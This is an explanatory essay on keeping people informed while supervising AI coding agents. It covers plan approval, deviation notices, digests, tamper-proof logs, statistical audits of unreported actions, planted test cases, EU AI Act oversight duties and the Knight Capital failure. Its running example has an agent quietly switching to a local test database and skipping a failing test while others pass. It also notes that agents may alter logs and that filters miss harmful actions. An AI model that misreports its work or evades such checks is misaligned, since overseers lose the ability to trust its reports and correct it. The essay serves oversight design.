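Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, and suggests that users scrutinise plans more. That may be true, but the rates would differ even if users read both equally carefully. Most permission requests give them little reason to refuse, whereas a plan can be safe and still use the wrong library or do more than the developer wanted.

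Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to get it revised. If a developer sends a plan back twice and accepts the third version, two of three plans may count as rejected even though the developer never opposed the task. A session also contains far more permission requests than plans. At these rates, 13 requests produce as many refusals on average as one plan.

As with single commands, the rate doesn't show how many bad plans people approve. Anthropic could measure this by inserting a serious flaw into some plans and counting how many testers notice it.

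### Reporting departures from the plan

An approved plan is more useful if software checks the agent's work against it. The plan then has to contain terms that software can check, such as which folders the agent may edit, which database it tests against and how many tests should run. The harness notifies the supervisor only when the agent's actions differ from these terms.

In the database example, the developer would have received one such notice that the tests now used a local copy instead of the shared database, and another an hour later that only 211 of the 212 tests had run. Neither edit seemed worth a message by itself, and they stand out only when compared with what the developer had agreed to.

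The number of notices depends largely on how precisely the developer and agent write the plan. If the third step were "test the changes", neither action would count as a departure. If the plan listed every file, the developer would get a notice each time the agent found another one that needed editing.

Plans also change for good reasons. In the first of the three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, some participants liked the agent to adapt its plan when it met an obstacle, but others wanted to see more clearly what had changed. Several changed their own goals after seeing partial results. The harness should therefore update the plan once a developer accepts a departure from it, or the developer will keep getting notices about a change they have already accepted.

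This method can't catch a bad plan that the agent carries out exactly. If the developer and the agent both forgot that some customers have only one name, a script that splits names in two could match the plan and still damage the records.

### Showing the current state

A display updates information in place, whereas each notice adds more to read. A line such as "211 of 212 tests run, local database" takes up the same space after 300 actions as after three, and the developer can look at it whenever convenient. A display can also show trends, information that the crew of China Airlines flight 006 lacked as the autopilot neared its limit. For a coding agent, useful trends might include the number of skipped tests, repeated attempts at the same step, and the time since all the tests last passed.

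The display should let a busy developer see at a glance, or even from the corner of an eye, whether a change is worth dropping other work for. A red dot that appears after every change doesn't help, because the developer must open it to learn whether it matters. If the dot is labelled "waiting for your decision", the developer knows what is needed without opening it and can finish a sentence before responding.

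Some of the best evidence on such displays comes from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019). In three experiments, licensed operators ran a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, and the researchers varied how much of the automation's activity the control room displayed.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), includes two in which the automation worked on individual parts of a plant, for example through controllers and safety interlocks. The improved displays showed automatic activity next to the equipment it affected. Operators also had detailed displays for particular controllers, and spoken and visual messages. Operators with this information responded faster to disturbances, noticed more deviations,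 achieved more of their goals and found the work less demanding.

Telling operators the reason for an event also seemed to matter. Their ratings of their own situation awareness improved when spoken feedback explained which equipment had failed and why, but not when the feedback covered only which equipment had failed. Van de Merwe and colleagues caution that such ratings may reflect people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

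In the remaining experiment, an automated agent started up the whole plant by itself. Two extra displays showed which step the agent was on, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts. Operators with these displays didn't achieve more, report better awareness or find the work easier than operators without them. They also noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked less of its information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate displays drew attention away from the plant, and that operators struggled to monitor both the plant and the agent.

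This experiment changed both the kind of automation and where its activity appeared, so it can't show which change removed the benefit. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending the earlier results to agents. A coding agent that works through a whole task is more like the automated start-up than a valve controller. A panel that lists every step the agent takes might have the same drawback, so it seems safer to put the important facts where the developer already looks, such as a "1 skipped" next to the test result.

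### What can run silently

Some automation needs no display at all. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, give the example of electronic stability control, which corrects a car's loss of traction without telling the driver. They expect that showing operators all the inner workings of advanced automation would almost certainly overload them.

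Their opposite example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight control software pushed the nose down whenever a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing assumed pilots would never have to deal with this function, so the company left it out of their manual and training and gave them no way to see when it was active. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor triggered the function, and the pilots fought a system they didn't know about.

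Skraaning and colleagues leave open whether there is a general rule for what can stay hidden. But in both examples, the designers expected that the person would never have to step in, and on the 737 MAX they were wrong. A coding agent can probably leave automatic code formatting out of its reports, since a failure rarely calls for more than running the formatter again. It should report a change of test database, because the developer may have to judge whether the results are still valid.

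### A live map of a project

In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) tested a state display for coding. Their interface draws a project as a map of its functions, with arrows showing how they depend on each other. Parts of the map blink while the agent reads or edits the files behind them, and the parts it changed stay highlighted. Sixteen developers completed three tasks that built on one another, half with the map and a chat window and half with only the chat.

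The two groups scored about the same on a test of understanding at the end, with a median of 6.0 out of 16 for the group with the map and 5.5 for the group without it. But they seemed to understand different things. Of the 44 points each group earned, the group with the map earned 37 for explaining how parts of the project related and 7 for locating code, while the other group earned 27 and 17. A language model graded the answers, and with eight people in each group, chance could explain the difference.

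The clearest difference was in speed. Developers without the map typically took 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while those with it kept roughly the same pace. Chou and colleagues think the map helped people carry their understanding from one task to the next.

People used the map much more to look at things than to direct the agent. They began 43 of their 47 requests to the agent in the chat. Of the 19 updates that marked which parts had changed, only nine led them to look at an affected part before making another request. All eight participants admitted accepting some changes without properly checking them, perhaps because the tasks came with tests that visibly passed. They also trusted the agent slightly less than the other group did, which might be a good thing, but the study can't show whether their trust was better justified.

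### How often to send a digest

Like reading notices in batches, a digest interrupts the supervisor less often but makes them wait longer for information. Two participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues similarly preferred to answer the agent's questions in a single interruption. For actions that the supervisor doesn't need a chance to stop beforehand, a designer can estimate a sensible interval between digests by weighing reading time against delay.

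Suppose a digest takes r minutes to read, including the time to switch tasks, and arrives every T minutes. Reading then takes up r/T of the developer's time. A mistake waits T/2 minutes on average for the next digest. If the agent makes m mistakes a minute, and each minute of delay adds a minute of repair work, the delay costs m × T/2 for every minute the agent works. A longer interval lowers the reading cost and raises the delay cost, and their sum is smallest when the two are equal:

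T = √(2r / m)

If each digest takes two minutes to read and a mistake happens every four hours, the best interval between digests is about 31 minutes. Reading then takes about four minutes an hour, and the delay in catching mistakes adds another four. In the earlier example, reading a notice for every action took 20 minutes an hour. The estimates of reading time and mistake rate don't have to be exact, because the best interval depends only on the square root of their ratio. If mistakes were four times as common, the interval would fall by half, to about 15 minutes.

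The formula assumes that the reader spots each mistake in the next digest. If the reader misses one, the agent may keep building on it for hours, and more frequent digests won't help unless they make the mistake easier to see.

### How readers miss errors in an agent's record

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied what makes an error easy to see. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for an agent that uses a web browser. The interface shows what the researchers call a trace, which consists of the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions and a series of screenshots. The participants reviewed the agent's work as a whole, so the results apply more directly to digests and logs than to notices or approval requests.

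In one study, people who used the original interface to run several tasks at once found the trace long, repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. Ten of 12 attempts to compare the prices of annual and daily aquarium tickets ended with a wrong answer. In six of these attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for children and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer.

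The trace could also be wrong. In a pizza order, it recorded that the agent had added three items to the basket when there were only two, and the participant believed it.

The researchers then tested three kinds of summary on people who had to judge whether a finished answer was correct. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short written account with links to screenshots. The third, called a specification, listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the written account and 65% with the specification. The summaries covered different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference.

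People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A sensible sequence of steps can include a badly executed one, and the flowchart emphasized the sequence, making poor execution easy to overlook. The specification took the longest to use, almost nine minutes per answer versus six and a half for the others, and some people felt lost without the order of events.

The final study therefore combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and selecting it took the reader to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the redesigned one, and half of the answers were wrong. The published averages imply these totals:

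| | Original display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, of 48 | 35 (73%) | 37 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing one, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The redesigned display didn't help people catch more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the original display. People did catch errors about 15% faster, but with so few participants this could be chance. The rise in confidence among people who missed an error is only slightly better established, but it is more worrying because a confident reviewer has little reason to look again.

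The green ticks may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers prepared the entries by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as complete still got a tick. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Some said they wouldn't take that much trouble in everyday work.

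### A digest of 200 actions

Suppose the database session has reached 200 actions, and the request to run the script on the real database is still waiting. In 118 of those actions, the agent read files, searched or tracked its progress. Another 46 were edits to nine files, and 24 were test runs. The remaining 12 either tried and failed to reach the shared test database or set up the local copy.

To turn this into a digest, the software can drop the 118 actions that changed nothing of interest and group the 46 edits by purpose. It keeps the latest test result and any change in the number of tests. It keeps a failed command only if the agent never got the same result another way, or got it by changing something the developer had agreed to. It then compares the settings with the plan and adds any decision the developer still has to make.

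| Part of the digest | What the developer reads | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Store customers' first and last names separately | The approved plan |
| Changes | A conversion script, the code that reads names, and the test settings (nine files) | The edits, grouped by a model |
| Assumptions | The local test database contains every kind of customer record that the real one does | A model's comparison of the settings with the plan |
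| Irreversible steps | None so far; the waiting script would delete the old name column | Fixed rules applied to the log and the script |
| Failures | Could not reach the shared test database. One test failed on older customer records and no longer runs; the other 211 pass | The results of commands and tests |
| Open decisions | Run the script on the real database now, or first restore the skipped test? | The waiting approval request |

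This takes about a minute to read, while 200 notices at 20 seconds each would take 67 minutes. It also gives the developer the facts they lacked in the earlier version of the example.

The harness can take failures and irreversible steps from test results and fixed rules, so the digest doesn't rely on the agent's own account of them. The digest also leaves out lines such as "all tests pass" with a green tick, which would be true only of the tests that ran. Participants in the Microsoft studies wanted to know what the agent had looked for and not found, and a digest can similarly include what the agent was supposed to do but didn't.

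The assumptions are the least reliable part. Software can detect the change of database because the plan named a different one. But if nobody thought about customers with only one name, that assumption appears in neither the plan nor the log. A separate model might find it by reading the script. Two participants in the final Microsoft study became wary when the display listed few or no assumptions, and they were right to, because a short list may be incomplete.

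### Opening the detail beneath a summary

Each line of the digest should link to the log entries behind it. If the line about failures opens eight entries, the developer can read them in under three minutes instead of searching through all 200. Such links seem to get people to look further. In the final Microsoft study, every participant used the text of the trace at some point, compared with half in the study of the three summaries, where the full trace was in a separate panel.

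Participants who looked further often checked whatever was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. Letting people decide how much to see may not help either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automation more accurately when it showed more about itself, but that letting them choose the amount worked no better than a fixed setting.

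A designer therefore can't leave an important fact one click away and count on the supervisor to find it. Several participants in the Microsoft studies examined the agent's work only when something in the final answer looked wrong. If the digest listed the changes and the 211 passing tests but left the skipped test in the log, the developer would have no particular reason to open the log.

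## Checking the actions nobody was shown

A supervisor who reads only the messages a filter sends can count its false alarms but not its misses. In the example of the filter that sends 109 messages from 10,000 actions, nine of the messages are about harmful actions. The filter missed one harmful action if the agent took ten, and 21 if it took 30. The supervisor gets the same 109 messages in both cases, so reading them more carefully wouldn't reveal the difference.

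A failing filter can make an agent look safer. If an update makes the filter miss deletions, the supervisor gets fewer warnings and may conclude that the agent has become more careful. A team can't judge its own filter from published miss rates, which range from about 6% to 70% for Claude Code's classifier. The team has to examine the actions the filter left out and test whether people notice the harmful actions it does show them.

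### A complete log

Nobody can check unreported actions without a record of them, so the log should cover every action, whether or not the supervisor was told about it. The harness should write the log, so that the record doesn't depend on the agent's own account. It should also store the log where the agent can't change it, because an agent that can delete a directory can often delete a log file too.

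*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient when people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or breakdowns in oversight. If a filter chooses which actions the supervisor sees, the log would also need the filter's score for each action, the exact message the supervisor received, and when and how they responded. Someone investigating a deletion could then tell whether the filter missed it, the message described it badly, or the supervisor approved it within a second.

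Because the log is separate from the messages, a designer can cut messages without losing evidence and add log entries without interrupting anyone. Reid and colleagues recommend search and summary tools for reading such records, and a test of whether people can use them. In the test, reviewers take a sample of completed jobs and try to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened, while the organisation measures their accuracy and speed. In the database example, a reviewer should be able to find out when the agent switched to the local copy and why it skipped a test.

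### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act treats recording events and enabling human oversight as separate duties for systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but an ordinary coding agent would not. The European Commission's online edition sets out the duties in *Article 12*, *Article 14* and *Article 26*.

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These events are the ones relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation. The article doesn't mention sending these records to anyone, and its wording doesn't require a record of every action.

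Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to detect anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system's operation, and to keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must also inform the provider and the authorities about certain risks and serious incidents, so the messages the Act requires are only about exceptions.

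None of the three articles requires a notice of each action. Article 14 requires case-by-case review only for remote biometric identification. At least two people must separately confirm an identification before an organisation acts on it, which amounts to an approval request every time. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Since the legislators wrote this rule for one kind of system, they probably didn't intend a similar one for the others. A provider's instructions could still call for frequent notices, and the organisation using the system would have to follow them.

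Sending too many notices might even count against an organisation, because a supervisor who can't keep up with them can't reliably detect anomalies. This interpretation is untested. Mitchell and colleagues point out that governance frameworks give some guidance on what overseers must be able to do, but hardly address whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

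The same regulation calls for European Commission guidelines covering all three articles. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has already published a non-binding guide to Article 14. In it, the agency says that human intervention in every decision cycle is impossible or undesirable in many cases. It also says that the less oversight a person can exercise, the more demanding the other checks and governance need to be, which is a good argument for auditing a filter.

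Technical standards are still in draft. In December 2025, AESIA referred to a planned European standard that combined logging, transparency and human oversight. The drafters have since separated them. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers logging alone, while DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of another part, covers oversight. The oversight draft, open for public comment until 7 October 2026, has separate headings for retrospective review, intervention after an alert, continuous monitoring, overload and testing for automation bias.

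### Random samples of unreported actions

With a complete log, an auditor can read a random sample of the actions the filter didn't report. Often the sample will contain no harmful action, but this doesn't prove there are none. If a share p of the unreported actions is harmful, the chance that n independently chosen actions are all harmless is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The approximate 95% upper limit is the value of p that would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time. Setting the expression to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives

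n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen unreported actions and finds none harmful, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of unreported actions are harmful. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about three divided by the number of samples. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 samples with no harmful actions, or nearly 17 hours of reading at 20 seconds each.

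Even with a rate that low, a filter could be missing most harmful actions. Suppose an organisation's agents take 100,000 actions in a month, and the filter sends 1,090 messages, 90 of them about harmful actions. If the auditor reads 3,000 of the 98,910 unreported actions and finds none harmful, there could still be about 99 harmful actions among the unreported ones, which would mean that the filter missed more than half of all harmful actions. To show that it missed no more than ten, the auditor would have to read nearly a quarter of the unreported actions without finding a harmful one, which would take about 130 hours.

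The calculation assumes the auditor recognises every harmful action in the sample. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. They may therefore need much longer than 20 seconds for some actions, for example to find out who owned a deleted file. Actions within one session also tend to go wrong together, so 3,000 actions from ten sessions are much weaker evidence than 3,000 actions that each come from a different session. After a significant update to the agent or the filter, the auditor has to start counting again.

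### Sampling where mistakes cost most

A simple random sample consists mostly of file reads and other actions that could do little damage. If 100,000 unreported actions include 5,000 deletions, uploads and changes to shared systems, an auditor who has time to read 1,500 actions would see about 75 of those 5,000 in a simple random sample. The auditor can learn more about serious mistakes by sampling high-consequence actions more heavily.

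| | High-consequence actions (5,000) | Other actions (95,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Number read in a simple random sample | About 75 | About 1,425 |
| Upper limit on harmful actions if all are clean | 200 | 200 |
| Number read with heavier sampling of high-consequence actions | 1,000 | 500 |
| Upper limit on harmful actions if all are clean | 15 | 570 |

Each limit is calculated by applying the rule of three to one group and multiplying by the group's size. With the same amount of reading, the auditor lowers the limit on high-consequence mistakes from 200 to 15. The limit on other mistakes rises from 200 to 570, which is a good trade if most of them would be easy to reverse.

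If the heavier sample contains harmful actions, the auditor has to correct for the uneven sampling before estimating the total. Each high-consequence action in the sample represents five (5,000 / 1,000), while each of the others represents 190 (95,000 / 500). If the auditor finds two harmful actions in the high-consequence group and none in the other, the estimate is 2 × 5 = 10 harmful actions in 100,000, or 0.01%. Dividing two by the 1,500 sampled actions would give 0.13%, about 13 times too high.

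A single harmful action among the 500 would add 190 to the estimate, so the estimate is unreliable when the auditor reads few low-consequence actions. But leaving those actions out would be worse, because the designer may have sorted some actions wrongly, as Claude Code's fixed rules did with some harmful file edits.

### Planted test cases

Checking random samples of unreported actions tests the filter but not the person who reads its messages. To test the reader, an organisation can insert messages about actions it knows to be harmful and count how many the reader catches. Airports test screeners this way with threat image projection, in which software adds an image of a weapon or other banned item to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and afterwards notifies the screener that it was a test.

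Reid and colleagues recommend something similar for approval requests, using invented failures, known bad outputs or replays of near misses. For a replay, someone with plenty of time first works out the right answer. The organisation then compares that answer with what supervisors catch under their normal workload, to get an idea of what they miss.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used planted test cases, since the dangerous command appeared only in the text of the approval request. It measured the group's refusal rate to within about two percentage points, but each tester saw only one command, so it couldn't measure any individual's skill. Even someone who catches 16 of 20 test cases might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%, and at two tests a week, those 20 cases would take ten weeks. Test cases are therefore more useful for judging a team or a message design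 than for ranking people.

These tests may also help people detect real threats, by making harmful actions seem less rare. In visual search, the only remedy that worked for Wolfe and colleagues combined frequent targets with feedback. Frequent targets alone may not be enough. The students in the phone-app experiment became less careful even though forbidden permissions were common, perhaps because missing one had no consequence. So it seems wise to tell readers promptly when they miss a test.

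Test cases give the reader more to review, but far fewer are needed if the messages are filtered first. Adding 11 test cases to the 109 filtered messages would raise the share of harmful ones from 8% to 17% and take less than four minutes to read. Without the filter, reaching the same share among all 10,000 actions would take nearly 2,000 test cases, or 11 hours of reading. The extra cases can also make the reader less reliable. In Turan's model of a tiring reviewer, adding five to a queue of 30 requests lowers average reliability from 99% to 97%.

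Notices are harder to test than approval requests because they require no reply, so the reader needs a way to flag anything that looks wrong. A fake notice planted as a test could leave a developer believing the agent had deleted something. The software should quickly tell the developer that it was a test and label it as one in the log.

An organisation can also measure the filter and the reader together by submitting test cases to the filter. If the filter forwards 90% of these cases and the reader catches 80% of those, together they catch 72%. Test cases can include only harms that somebody has thought of, but a random sample can reveal others.

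### Knight Capital's 97 emails

On 1 August 2012, employees of the US broker Knight Capital received 97 automated emails about a software fault before trading opened, and nobody acted on them. The fault cost the firm more than $460 million. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

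A few days earlier, Knight had begun installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still had an old function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders with that setting now activated the old function on the missed server.

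The emails began at about 8:01 a.m., when the router processed orders meant for pre-market trading. The emails named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received about one every 55 seconds until the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and employees generally didn't review them when they arrived.

Once trading opened, the eighth server kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades. Senior staff saw large positions building up on a monitoring screen, but the screen gave no automatic alerts and didn't show the firm's limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven updated servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

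The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the events by building the emails into its monitoring or by checking the installation a second time. The SEC's order doesn't state how many other automated emails the employees received, so we can't tell from it whether overload was the reason they didn't read these. But sending the information clearly wasn't enough, because employees treated the emails like a log even though they had the content of an alarm. One alarm about a new error since the installation, sent to someone responsible for responding, would probably have been more useful than 97 emails to a group. Planting a test email beforehand could have revealed that nobody was reading them.

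The SEC also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Software could have made that comparison without anyone reading individual orders, and would have detected that millions of orders were going out when only 212 had come in.

### What to measure

An organisation can use four measures to check whether its supervisors are still informed:

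| Measure | How to collect it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per hour | Count notices, approval requests and alarms separately for each supervisor | More messages in busy hours than the supervisor can read |
| Time to respond | Record when a message arrives, when the supervisor opens it and when they answer | Long waits, or answers too fast for anyone to have read the message |
| Misses found by audit | Sample unreported actions and weight the results | A serious harmful action, or a rising estimate |
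| Understanding | Ask the supervisor what the system is doing and compare the answer with the log | An important change that the supervisor doesn't know about |

Reid and colleagues also recommend tracking how old the approval queue is and how often reviewers override the system.

The number of messages can fall because the filter has improved or because it misses more, so the count is useful only alongside the audit results. Similarly, an average response time of 30 seconds could mean that a supervisor reads each request for half a minute, or that they leave it unread for 29 seconds and then click instantly. For notices, the software can usually record only whether someone opened them.

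Someone can measure a developer's understanding by pausing a session at an unexpected moment and asking questions based on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. In the database example, the questions could cover which database the tests are using, why no test is failing, and what might happen if the script ran on the real database. A developer who thinks the tests still use the shared database has missed an important change. The log then shows whether they received a notice about it. If they did, the designer needs to make that notice clearer or send fewer others. If they didn't, the filter or the digest should have included the change.
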